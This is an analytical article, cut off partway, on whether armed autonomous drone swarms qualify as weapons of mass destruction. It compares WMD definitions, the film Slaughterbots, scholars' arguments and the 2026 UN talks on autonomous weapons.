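# Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and the casualty thresholds for catastrophic AI risk

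## Drones, swarms and the 2017 film

A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard, usually a small aircraft. A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust their behaviour to one another to reach a shared goal. Since 2017, a number of AI researchers and arms-control scholars have argued that armed drones that choose their own targets could kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), because a few people could launch any number of them. The term WMD usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A short film called *Slaughterbots* brought the idea to a wide public. Much of the argument since then has depended on loosely used words, especially "swarm".

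### What counts as a swarm

Scholars of drone swarms take their definitions largely from *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force by Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on uncrewed systems and WMD terrorism. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he defines a drone as any uncrewed platform on land, at sea, in the air or in space. Some people use the word only for vehicles that a human pilot flies remotely, but in ordinary usage it now also covers those controlled by a program.

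Kallenborn defines a swarm as a group of drones in which each one changes its own behaviour in response to communication with the others, without waiting for a person to tell it to. The drones may be miles apart, and some may carry sensors while others carry weapons. The definition doesn't depend on size, so a group of three drones can qualify even though a group of ten thousand may not.

Drones en masse are many drones used together without that communication. One or more people coordinate everything the drones do, either live or by programming them beforehand. Kallenborn thinks the difference matters in practice, partly because human attention limits how much a mass of drones can do, and partly because anyone can use shop-bought drones en masse, while getting drones to communicate and adapt is a hard technical problem, hardest of all for groups without a state behind them. (Armies also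 speak of "swarming" as a tactic, meaning an attack from all directions at once. Mongol horse archers did it in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, so the older military writing on swarming isn't about drones.)

Most people who have seen a great many drones at once saw them at a light show. DroneXL (2026) reported that a Chinese company set a world record on 3 February 2026 by flying 22,580 drones over Hefei from a single computer. Three other Chinese companies broke the record with 33,615 in May, and Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* describes their display as "a single swarm". It probably wasn't a swarm in the sense above. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes such shows as entirely pre-programmed, with each drone following a path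 set in advance.

The thousand drones displayed at the 2018 Winter Olympics flew a fixed pattern and did not interact, as Verbruggen (2021) pointed out in *Drone swarms*. They were therefore not a swarm by Kallenborn's definition, although Kallenborn's own study cites the display as an example of the complex behaviour that swarms make possible. This matters for the Modern War Institute article, which takes the growth of Intel's flights, from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, as a sign of how easily swarms can grow. If those flights worked as the Olympic one did, they are good evidence of how many drones one operator can put in the air, but hardly any evidence of how many can coordinate with one another.

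Waves of preprogrammed attack drones are a separate category. The standard example is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers. Its crew loads the route before launch, and strategists sometimes call a hundred Shaheds together a "rudimentary swarm", according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. "Drones en masse" is a more exact term. Over one weekend in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 munitions, most of them Shaheds and the rest missiles, and killed at least four civilians, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Massed Strikes*.

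Attacks on this scale are new. When Kallenborn looked in 2020 for a real case of drones used en masse, he found at most one, in January 2018, when 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said no one was injured. In November 2026, Moscow said Ukraine had fired 1,336 drones into Russia in a single night (ABC News, *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks*, 2026). Mass attacks may also be becoming more like true swarms. Some of the decoys that Russia sends with its Shaheds carry modems that let them share data with one another, according to Breaking Defense.

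The clearest public example of a true swarm is small. Ukrainian troops have used software from a local company, Swarmer, to send out three drones together. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of one night attack. A human operator set the search area and gave the order to attack once the drones had found a target. One drone scouted and identified the target, and the software on the others determined when each would strike. An officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight, and the company had tested 25. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Swarmer's founder claims more than 70,000 operations, though it isn't clear how many involved drones coordinating with one another.

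None of these cases combines very large numbers of drones with coordination among them. The displays use up to tens of thousands of drones, which do not coordinate with one another. The bombardments use up to about a thousand, with little or no coordination. In the publicly documented combat cases where drones clearly respond to one another, the groups have fewer than ten.

Experts disagree about whether even these small groups count as swarms. Kallenborn, again writing for the Modern War Institute, dates the first use of a true swarm in combat to May 2021, when Israel used one against "dozens" of targets during its conflict with Hamas, but concedes that little is known about the event. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, say they have seen no true swarm anywhere. They reserve the word for a group that shares one picture of its surroundings and keeps working with no leader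 and no central controller. This test is much stricter than Kallenborn's, and it calls for some caution because Bates runs a start-up that sells the kind of software it requires. According to RUSI's commentary, which falls between these two views, armed forces have shown swarms in live-fire trials "to an extent" but have not used them on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. By Kallenborn's definition, small swarms exist, but large armed ones have yet to appear in public.

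### Full autonomy

Whether drones communicate with one another is a separate question from who selects their targets. Kallenborn calls a weapon fully autonomous when it is both self-mobile and self-targeting, meaning it moves and selects its targets without a human decision on each attack. People still build it, launch it and decide what kind of target it should look for.

Target selection and mobility are both necessary. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can select targets in the demilitarised zone on the border with the North, but it can't move, and the zone holds few civilians. Kallenborn imagines such a turret on the Antarctic sea ice, where it would threaten almost nobody unless someone gave it wheels and it reached a research station. A Shahed with a preloaded route is the reverse case, since it flies itself but a person chose the destination. The Ukrainian trio falls in between, because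 a person sets the area and orders the attack and software handles the rest.

At least one weapon in use probably meets the full definition. Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted drones found none of the components an operator would need to control them, and observers have seen them choose targets independently and act in groups. CSIS adds that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

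Kallenborn calls a weapon with all these properties an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm, and it is the only kind of swarm he classes as a WMD. An unarmed swarm is not a weapon, and he sees a swarm whose operators approve each target as morally no different from any other long-range munition.

### *Slaughterbots*

The film came out on 12 November 2017, the date on the notice *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017) from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and CHAI's principal investigator, was the main person behind the film. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid for it.

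The film runs for just under eight minutes. The chief executive of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, presents a tiny drone with face recognition and an explosive charge, and an audience watches it destroy a mannequin's head. The company's pitch includes the line people tend to remember, that $25 million of these drones can wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to assassinate politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and warns that the technology already exists and that time to act is short.

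The $25 million figure is a fictional salesman's line and deserves no more weight than that. It isn't based on any estimate of how many drones would reach a victim. In an interview with Crowder for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2017), Russell was asked about another of the salesman's boasts, that nothing could stop the drones. He answered that "of course, he would say that", but added that he knew of no effective countermeasures himself. All the drones in the film are computer-generated. The production company came up with the sales presentation, and little of Russell's original one-page outline made it into the script.

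Russell made the film because he and his colleagues were failing to get their worry across to the public, the press and officials. He told Crowder about a meeting with a very senior US defence official who assured him, in all seriousness, that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell said the film was meant to show their actual worry, which was that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". The title also came from a problem with wording. The team had been saying "drones" for lack of a better word, which annoyed American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft included in discussions of a treaty.

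The film was made to promote a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Russell presented it in Geneva during a week of United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), the event was hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants such a ban. More than 70 countries took part in the talks and agreed to continue them. Russell estimated the chance of a ban within ten years at below 50%.

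According to Kallenborn, the film had more than 70 million views across social media by the end of 2018. Its critics included the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thought fairly simple defences would defeat the drones it depicts. When the institute released a sequel four years after the original, it acknowledged that some people had called the scenario unrealistic, according to Jones (2021) in *Special Newsletter*.

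Russell's reasoning requires drones that can find their own targets, but not necessarily a swarm, since a thousand drones could do this without communicating with each other. Such drones don't fit neatly into either of Kallenborn's two categories, because no person coordinates them and they don't coordinate with each other. But Kallenborn grants that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify as a WMD, whether or not it is part of a swarm.

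### Deaths, casualties and the label

"Mass casualties" include people injured as well as killed, and the injured can outnumber the dead many times over. By Kallenborn's figures, gas caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths in the First World War, so roughly one casualty in fourteen died. Comparing that casualty figure with the death toll of a bombing would overstate the deadliness of gas by a factor of about fourteen. The same mistake is possible with drones. The Modern War Institute article argues that swarms could pass any threshold for mass destruction, whether that is one thousand casualties, two thousand or some other number. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that they could kill that many people. Some laws add to the confusion by counting deaths and serious injuries together.

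Passing a threshold of deaths or casualties does not make something a WMD. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed thousands of people with airliners, but hardly anyone would class airliners with nuclear warheads. Kallenborn raises the attacks as an objection to any definition based only on the amount of harm. Such a definition can also exclude traditional WMDs, almost all of which, Kallenborn says, can come in a trivially small size. Ricin, for example, is a toxin, and toxins count among chemical and biological weapons, yet its best-known use killed one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov.

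Whether drone swarms count as weapons of mass destruction is also a separate question from how many people they could kill. Governments have treaties and agencies for weapons of mass destruction, and would have to decide whether these cover a new weapon before anyone had used it. The number of deaths is an empirical question, and depends on how many drones an attacker could launch, how many would get through and how many people each would kill.

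Two questions follow. The first is whether drones that choose their own targets could kill as many people as the term "weapon of mass destruction" suggests, judging by past drone attacks and the record of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The second is whether such an attack would count as a catastrophic risk from AI under the laws of California and New York and under AI developers' own safety rules.

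## What makes a weapon one of mass destruction

No definition of "weapon of mass destruction" is generally accepted. Seth Carus, an analyst at the US National Defense University, found 20 different definitions within the US government alone. Kallenborn reports that the definitions fall into six groups. Three are lists of weapons: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; those three plus radiological weapons (CBRN); and CBRN plus high explosives. The fourth group includes CBRN weapons only if they cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people. The fifth includes any weapon with those effects, and the sixth extends to mass disruption, which could include a cyberattack.

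Kallenborn sees two ideas behind these definitions. Some people define WMD by the type of weapon and others by the scale of its effect (the fourth group does both). A drone with ordinary explosives can't be a WMD if the term means CBRN, however many people it helps to kill. If the term covers any weapon that kills on a large enough scale, drones used in a big enough attack qualify, but so might many other weapons.

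### Official definitions

The United Nations definition uses both ideas. It lists atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and adds any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or to the others on the list. Carus considers it authoritative. Kallenborn dates the definition to 1946 both in *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (2020), an article for the magazine War on the Rocks, and in his study for the US Air Force.

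In January 1946 the General Assembly set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction", but it didn't define them. The definition came in August 1948 from the Commission for Conventional Armaments, which needed to know which weapons it was responsible for. Everything outside the definition counted as conventional, including the incendiary bombs that had burned much of Dresden and Tokyo only three years earlier. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, the lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez argues that large drone swarms are WMD in law, and takes her wording from a 1977 General Assembly resolution that reaffirmed the 1948 definition.

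Kallenborn finds the UN wording useless for classifying new weapons, because chemical and biological weapons can be tiny. If the ricin pellet that killed Georgi Markov belongs on the list, he argues, then every weapon from a handgun to a tank is "comparable in destructive effect" to something on it. This reading seems too literal, since the commission presumably meant gas and germs as armies would use them. Even so, it is hard to say how destructive a weapon must be to qualify. By Kallenborn's figures, gas killed about 90,000 people during the entire First World War, and the one bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least as many.

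The US military uses a narrower definition. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes it from an official dictionary of military terms. The definition covers CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties" and excludes any means of transport that can be separated from the weapon. It therefore doesn't cover drones armed with explosives, no matter how many there are. If a drone carried nerve gas, the gas would be the WMD and the drone would usually be only the vehicle. Viveros Álvarez makes the same point about small groups of drones with CBRN payloads.

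US criminal law goes to the opposite extreme. Section 2332a of the federal criminal code makes it an offence to use a WMD without lawful authority. Its definition of a WMD begins with "any destructive device as defined in section 921" (U.S. Code, 2020). PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2332a* summarises the other three categories as weapons that spread toxic chemicals, involve biological agents or toxins, or release dangerous radiation. Section 921, in the chapter on firearms, defines destructive devices as explosive, incendiary or poison-gas bombs, grenades and mines, along with rockets and missiles above a very small size and similar devices. A grenade is therefore a WMD under this law, so a single drone carrying one would qualify even if nobody died.

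Prosecutors use the clause this way. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people, the FBI's criminal complaint called a pressure-cooker bomb a WMD, according to Fandom's *Weapons of mass destruction*. The federal indictment of Zacarias Moussaoui over the September 11 plot applied the term to airliners. This breadth is convenient for prosecutors, but it doesn't help identify which weapons could kill thousands.

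### Kallenborn's three tests

Kallenborn is satisfied with neither a list nor a threshold, so he asks why people treat WMD differently from other weapons. He finds three reasons: the harm they do, the moral objection to using them, and the way they kill. He then assesses drone swarms against each.

**Degree of harm.** Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons can easily cause mass casualties. Radiological weapons can't, in Kallenborn's view, although they appear on most of the lists. He thinks swarms meet this criterion because more drones can be added to them. Ten thousand drones with large bombs and missiles would meet almost any threshold. In the War on the Rocks article, he uses a lower benchmark of a thousand drones, each with a hand grenade's worth of explosive, and says that a less arbitrary figure would need proper modelling. He also concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional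 WMD.

Many weapons could meet a casualty threshold if used in large enough numbers. Ten thousand artillery shells would meet almost any threshold, but howitzers aren't considered WMDs. If drone swarms are WMDs and howitzers aren't, the reason must be something other than how many people they could kill.

**Moral indiscriminateness.** The laws of war require combatants to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Kallenborn argues that this is impossible with WMD. Wind carries gas and germs to places the attacker didn't choose, and a nuclear blast is too large to confine. Air forces have also destroyed cities with conventional bombs, but he quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote of Dresden and Tokyo that "conventional bombing need not be as indiscriminate as this", whereas WMD seem designed for indiscriminate use.

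Most swarms do not meet this test, including any whose operators choose the targets. Kallenborn counts only armed, fully autonomous swarms, because he doubts that software can tell soldiers from civilians. The software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake through smoke or snow, then work out whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer, and whether a soldier is too sick or badly wounded to be a lawful target. Communication between drones could make matters worse, because a drone that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one may pass the mistake on to all the others. Viveros Álvarez imagines a swarm that attacks several school buses after a single drone has misidentified one.

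Kallenborn acknowledges that the risk to civilians depends heavily on where the weapon is used. There are few civilians in a minefield at sea, and a warship on the open ocean is easier to recognise than a guerrilla in a village. An army could also restrict a swarm to attacking other drones. He expects his conclusion to hold only for the near term, since better technology might make such swarms able to distinguish civilians from combatants.

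Kallenborn's view of the near term, written in 2020, relied on a 2012 forecast by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thought machines might manage some limited discrimination between civilians and combatants, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. AI systems have become far better at recognising objects since then, so telling a rake from a weapon is probably no longer much of an obstacle. Judging whether an armed farmer is taking part in a war is harder, and people get it wrong too.

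Unlike bullets and bombs, which kill by impact and blast, WMD kill by causing disease, asphyxiating people, disrupting the nervous system or emitting radiation. The harm can therefore continue after the attack, as infections spread or fallout settles, and it requires specific defences, such as vaccines, protective suits and radiation detectors. Drone swarms have no comparable way of killing. Kallenborn concludes that they are a new platform for existing payloads, and full autonomy doesn't change this.

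Armed, fully autonomous swarms therefore pass two of the three tests. Kallenborn classes them as WMD on that basis without explaining why two are enough, or why these two. Some CBRN weapons fail these tests. Radiological weapons fail the test of harm, by his own account, and the ricin pellet that killed Markov did little harm and hit a chosen target. The only feature all CBRN weapons share is the way they kill, which is the test swarms fail. Kallenborn would presumably reply that the tests apply to whole classes of weapon, since nearly every WMD also comes in trivial sizes. That answers the ricin example but not radiological weapons, which he thinks do too little harm as a class.

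States and terrorists have sought WMD to kill large numbers of people, deter enemies, assassinate individuals and keep opponents out of an area. Kallenborn expects swarms to be highly effective only at mass killing, against people with little protection. Swarms would be too unreliable as a deterrent because so many defences against drones exist. An assassin usually wants stealth, and the victim would probably see a swarm coming. A swarm could keep opponents out of an area only while its power lasted, which isn't long for small drones.

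### One person's agency

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, defines a WMD quite differently in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). For him, a weapon is a WMD if one person can use it to directly cause many deaths with very little additional support. Guns, tanks and aircraft are conventional because the number of people they kill rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing. Kallenborn's test of harm leaves out the number of people needed to cause the harm, such as the gun crews an army needs to fire ten thousand shells.

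In a footnote, Aguirre rejects three other possible marks of a WMD. He rejects destructiveness because chemical and biological weapons destroy only living things, and killing in a way that offends human sensibilities because the idea is too murky. He rejects indiscriminateness because a biological weapon that attacked only people with certain genetic markers would discriminate much better than today's germs, yet people would almost certainly still call it a WMD, and perhaps worry about it more.

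His definition has gaps too, including that it puts no number on "many". Timothy McVeigh, who had very little support, killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995. Aguirre comes closest to giving a figure in a reply to a sceptical reader, where he refers to "serious (like 1000+ casualties) WMDs".

The other gap is which people to count. A nuclear warhead needs an industry to build it and a military to look after it, so it passes only if the count starts at the moment of use. A swarm then passes too, even if a large factory made the drones and a government paid for them. Aguirre seems content with this. In the same reply, he agrees that smaller states making or buying such weapons are a far greater danger than a rogue terrorist organisation, though he adds that weapons do reach other hands from states. "One person's agency" therefore describes how many people it takes to launch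 an attack and leaves open how many it takes to prepare one.

### Indiscriminate and selective killing

Kallenborn worries that autonomous swarms can't tell people apart, but Aguirre expects them to discriminate among targets much better than other WMD, and to improve with time. He worries that attackers could select victims by ethnic group, language, clothing or individual identity, which he thinks would ease the moral qualms that might otherwise hold them back from mass killing. Stuart Russell's film is based on the same fear. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, notes that the salesman in the film offers to wipe out "the bad half" of a city, and that the attackers pick out their student victims from social media.

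One chapter of Kallenborn's study classes autonomous swarms as WMD because they are indiscriminate, and another warns that particularly nefarious states may want them for genocide, since ethnic markers are often visible and software may be able to detect them. These claims are consistent because "discriminate" has two meanings. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, which depends on what a person is doing and what condition they are in. The other meaning is picking out everyone who looks a certain way or whose face is on a list, which is much easier, so a machine could do it well while being very bad at what the law requires.

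The law also treats indiscriminate attacks and direct attacks on civilians as separate wrongs. An indiscriminate attack is one that isn't, or can't be, aimed at a military target. Killing civilians because they belong to some group is a direct attack on civilians, no matter how accurate the weapon is.

Ronald Arkin, another roboticist, thinks machines may eventually meet the legal standard better than people do. Kallenborn lists Arkin's six arguments. A robot is expendable, so it can hold its fire when in doubt. It may have better sensors than a human, it has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement, and it's less prone to see what it expects to see. It can also combine more information more quickly. And a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes.

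Kallenborn answers that freedom from emotion and bias matters little until machines have near-human judgement, and that the reporting argument doesn't apply to robots on their own. He replies to the argument from expendability that robots are still valuable military equipment, so their owners won't want to lose them. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his study, where the drones in a swarm are "readily disposable" and dangerous for that reason. An army that can accept losing a drone can also let it wait, though it may not choose to. Kallenborn is more convincing when he says that states may leave out careful ethical checks because they slow the weapon down.

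Viveros Álvarez gives another argument that large swarms are inherently indiscriminate. Once a swarm runs into the thousands, she argues, its operator can no longer follow what the drones are doing, so control is lost and mistakes become inevitable. But the drones may still be able to discriminate even if the operator can't follow each one. If Arkin turned out to be right, an unsupervised swarm might make fewer mistakes than a supervised platoon. Her legal support is also thin. She relies on dissenting opinions by two judges of the International Court of Justice, one from 1996 and one from 2016, to establish what sets WMD apart.

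Selective mass killing fits Kallenborn's moral test for WMD badly. Under that test, swarms would lose their claim to be WMD as recognition software improved, even as they became better tools for genocide. Aguirre's imaginary germ suggests that selective weapons should count too. People abhor gas and nuclear bombs partly because they can't spare bystanders, but a weapon that let a handful of people kill a hundred thousand chosen victims would deserve the same alarm. If so, Kallenborn's distinction between autonomous and supervised swarms loses much of its moral basis. The remaining difference is practical, since supervision takes people and a small group doesn't have many.

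Aguirre adds that selective weapons are more likely to be used. They would also leave buildings and land intact, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants to seize territory. The sceptical reader objected that countries go to war over national interests, and that history doesn't show them doing so more readily when their weapons become more precise. Aguirre partly conceded this, but replied that precision wasn't his main reason, and that autonomous weapons would also be harder to trace and less risky for the user.

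### Five cases

The definitions give very different answers about the same events. In the table, both drone attacks use fully autonomous drones with explosives.

| Case | UN wording | US military | US criminal law | Kallenborn | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricin pellet, one death | Yes, by type | Doubtful: too small | Yes | Passes only on method | No |
| September 11 airliners, almost 3,000 deaths | No: not developed as weapons | No | Prosecutors have argued so | No: not weapons | Arguably yes |
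| Firebombing of Dresden, up to 25,000 deaths | No: conventional | No | Bombs fit, but lawful use is exempt | No: passes only on harm | No: took thousands of airmen |
| Ten drones | No | No | Yes | No: too little harm | Only if they kill many |
| Ten thousand drones | If the effect is comparable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if very few people can launch them |

The bombing of Dresden in February 1945 killed more people than most chemical attacks, but no definition in the table counts the bombers as WMD. Aguirre's definition gives the clearest reason: the bombing killed few people per attacker. The raids involved more than 1,200 heavy bombers with crews of seven to ten, which is two or three deaths per airman. By comparison, the nineteen September 11 hijackers killed an average of more than 150 people each.

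The same arithmetic weakens his argument, because it puts the airliners close to the WMD category, and few people outside a courtroom would classify them that way. He could reply that an airliner isn't a weapon and that the hijackers used an entire airline industry. But the drones in a mass attack might also be civilian products.

The two drone attacks differ only in number, which is new for anyone trying to define a WMD. Existing WMD differ from other weapons in what they are made of, so an inspector can identify one before anyone uses it. No single drone in a swarm of ten thousand is a WMD, so a rule would have to set a number of drones. Kallenborn expects that if the number were a thousand, someone would build a swarm of 999. He still thinks such a rule is worthwhile because it would make a swarm of ten thousand less likely.

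### Whether to keep the term

Some scholars would rather drop the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", arguing that it lumps together weapons that work in different ways, differ enormously in how many people they can kill, and need different policies. The phrase also lends itself to political use. The usual example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government justified by accusing Iraq of hiding WMD. The accusation concerned chemical and biological weapons, but critics say the phrase led the public to fear them as if they were nuclear. The American Dialect Society had made it the word of the year for 2002, and according to Fandom a Michigan university put it on a list of expressions to banish for "Mis-use, Over-use and General Uselessness".

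Kallenborn grants that the term has clear flaws and often writes "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) himself because it's precise. He defends "WMD" because the alternatives are no better at separating unlike things. CBRN puts an acid attack by a lone criminal in the same category as a hydrogen bomb. More importantly, CBRN is a list of four kinds of weapon with no criterion for inclusion, so it offers no guidance on whether a newly invented weapon should be added.

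Kallenborn also cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17% of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria. Support rose to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its own people, and to 70% if it lost control of them. Because the questions named chemical weapons specifically, Kallenborn infers that people react strongly to chemical weapons as such, and that critics are wrong to blame the broader phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

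The poll doesn't fully support that conclusion, because nobody asked a second group the same question with "weapons of mass destruction" in place of "chemical weapons". It therefore doesn't show whether the phrase would have raised support further. The respondents had also lived through a decade of speeches that used the two terms more or less interchangeably. His argument about new weapons is stronger, though it relies heavily on a term that he himself says has no adequate definition. The term "WMD" at least lets people ask whether a new weapon belongs in the category, but it doesn't determine the answer.

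### What the label would change

Two treaties in force restrict "other weapons of mass destruction" without defining them. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other WMD in orbit or on the Moon, and the Seabed Treaty does the same for the ocean floor. Kallenborn's study lists a third, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, but it expired in 2009. If autonomous swarms are WMD, these treaties already apply to them. Kallenborn thinks that could matter, because drones need no life support and would suit both places. States might be tempted to leave the treaties in order to deploy swarms, which would also remove a barrier to nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither treaty covers an attack on a city by small aircraft launched nearby.

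Most of the other rules name the weapons they cover. Calling drones weapons of mass destruction wouldn't bring them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nor would it bring them under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and covers uncrewed vehicles only as a means of delivering those weapons. Viveros Álvarez accurately cites all of these as examples of what the label has led to, but states negotiated each one separately.

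Kallenborn hopes that if drone swarms were classed as weapons of mass destruction, governments would treat them as they do CBRN weapons, combining treaties and norms with export controls, other efforts to cut off supplies, and threats of force against users. He notes that the major powers have joined the main WMD treaties, while 32 states, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out of the treaty banning landmines. The comparison somewhat overstates what the label could achieve, because small drones have many civilian buyers, while nuclear materials and nerve agents have few. Aguirre also rejects landmines as a model for autonomous weapons and prefers the Biological Weapons Convention. He would begin by banning weapons like those in the film, which he thinks offer major powers little military advantage and are easy to abuse.

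Classifying a weapon as a WMD may also affect whether countries respond to its use with force. In 2012 President Obama warned that chemical weapons would change his view on intervening in Syria, and President Trump ordered strikes there in 2017 and 2018 after chemical attacks. Kallenborn suggests that a massacre by a swarm might bring a similar response if the world regarded swarms as WMD. This is a guess about how people would feel. People have been horrified by gas for more than a century, and officially classifying swarms as WMD might not make them feel any of that horror about drones. It could also give governments another pretext for war, as critics of the term fear.

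Viveros Álvarez expects the stigma of the WMD label alone to deter some states. She adds, correctly, that attacking civilians with a WMD would be a crime against humanity, even in peacetime. But the crime depends on a widespread or systematic attack against civilians, whatever the weapon, so sending ten thousand drones against a city would qualify even if drone swarms were not classed as WMDs.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

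A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover autonomous swarms whether or not they were classed as weapons of mass destruction. States have been discussing such a treaty since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and by choosing that forum they have treated these weapons as conventional. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

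In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, as chair, drafted the text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

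Support was broader still outside the convention, where 163 countries voted on 29 October for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. By then, the diplomats preparing the convention's review conference had a draft mandate from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes its schedule of fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish the negotiations in one year.

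The conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates ran over into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, and that phrase was among the last things cut.

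*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account is hearsay from closed meetings. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included the verb "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

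In the final version, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as disappointing, since Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026.

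Løvold concludes that states that want such rules will have to make them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States negotiated the landmine treaty that way in the 1990s, after the convention had failed to produce a ban, but several of the countries now developing autonomous weapons stayed out of the treaty.

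## The argument that autonomy lets a few people kill many

Stuart Russell set out the reasoning behind *Slaughterbots* nearly two years before the film appeared. In *Robots in war* (Russell, 2016), he calls a weapon scalable if someone can do more harm with it simply by having more of it. Kalashnikovs aren't scalable in this sense, because a million of them need a million soldiers to carry them, and supporting that many soldiers takes more or less an entire country. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them, with "no human pilots, no support personnel, no medical corps".

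In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell said, "As a logical consequence of autonomy, you also get scalability." He compared this to Google, which can double its service by buying twice as many computers. The Future of Life Institute's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* contrasts autonomous weapons with guns. An army that buys twice as many guns must also recruit twice as many soldiers, whereas the harm from autonomous weapons "depends solely on the quantity of Slaughterbots in your arsenal".

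Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself needs no operator of its own.
2. The number of weapons in an attack is therefore not limited by the number of people.
3. Factories can make the weapons cheaply and in very large numbers.
4. Each weapon that reaches a person can kill.
5. Enough of them reach people.

If all five premises hold, a small group could cause mass deaths. Autonomy supports only the first two. A drone's ability to pick its own target doesn't make it cheap, lethal or hard to stop, so "solely" is an overstatement. Records of real attacks are the evidence for how many people each drone kills and how many drones get past the defences. The other premises depend on what armies have fielded and what factories produce.

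### How much of an attack software handles

Armies have automated nearly every part of a drone attack, but rarely all of them in one weapon. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reports that people still pilot most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. Software takes over only for the last stretch of the flight.

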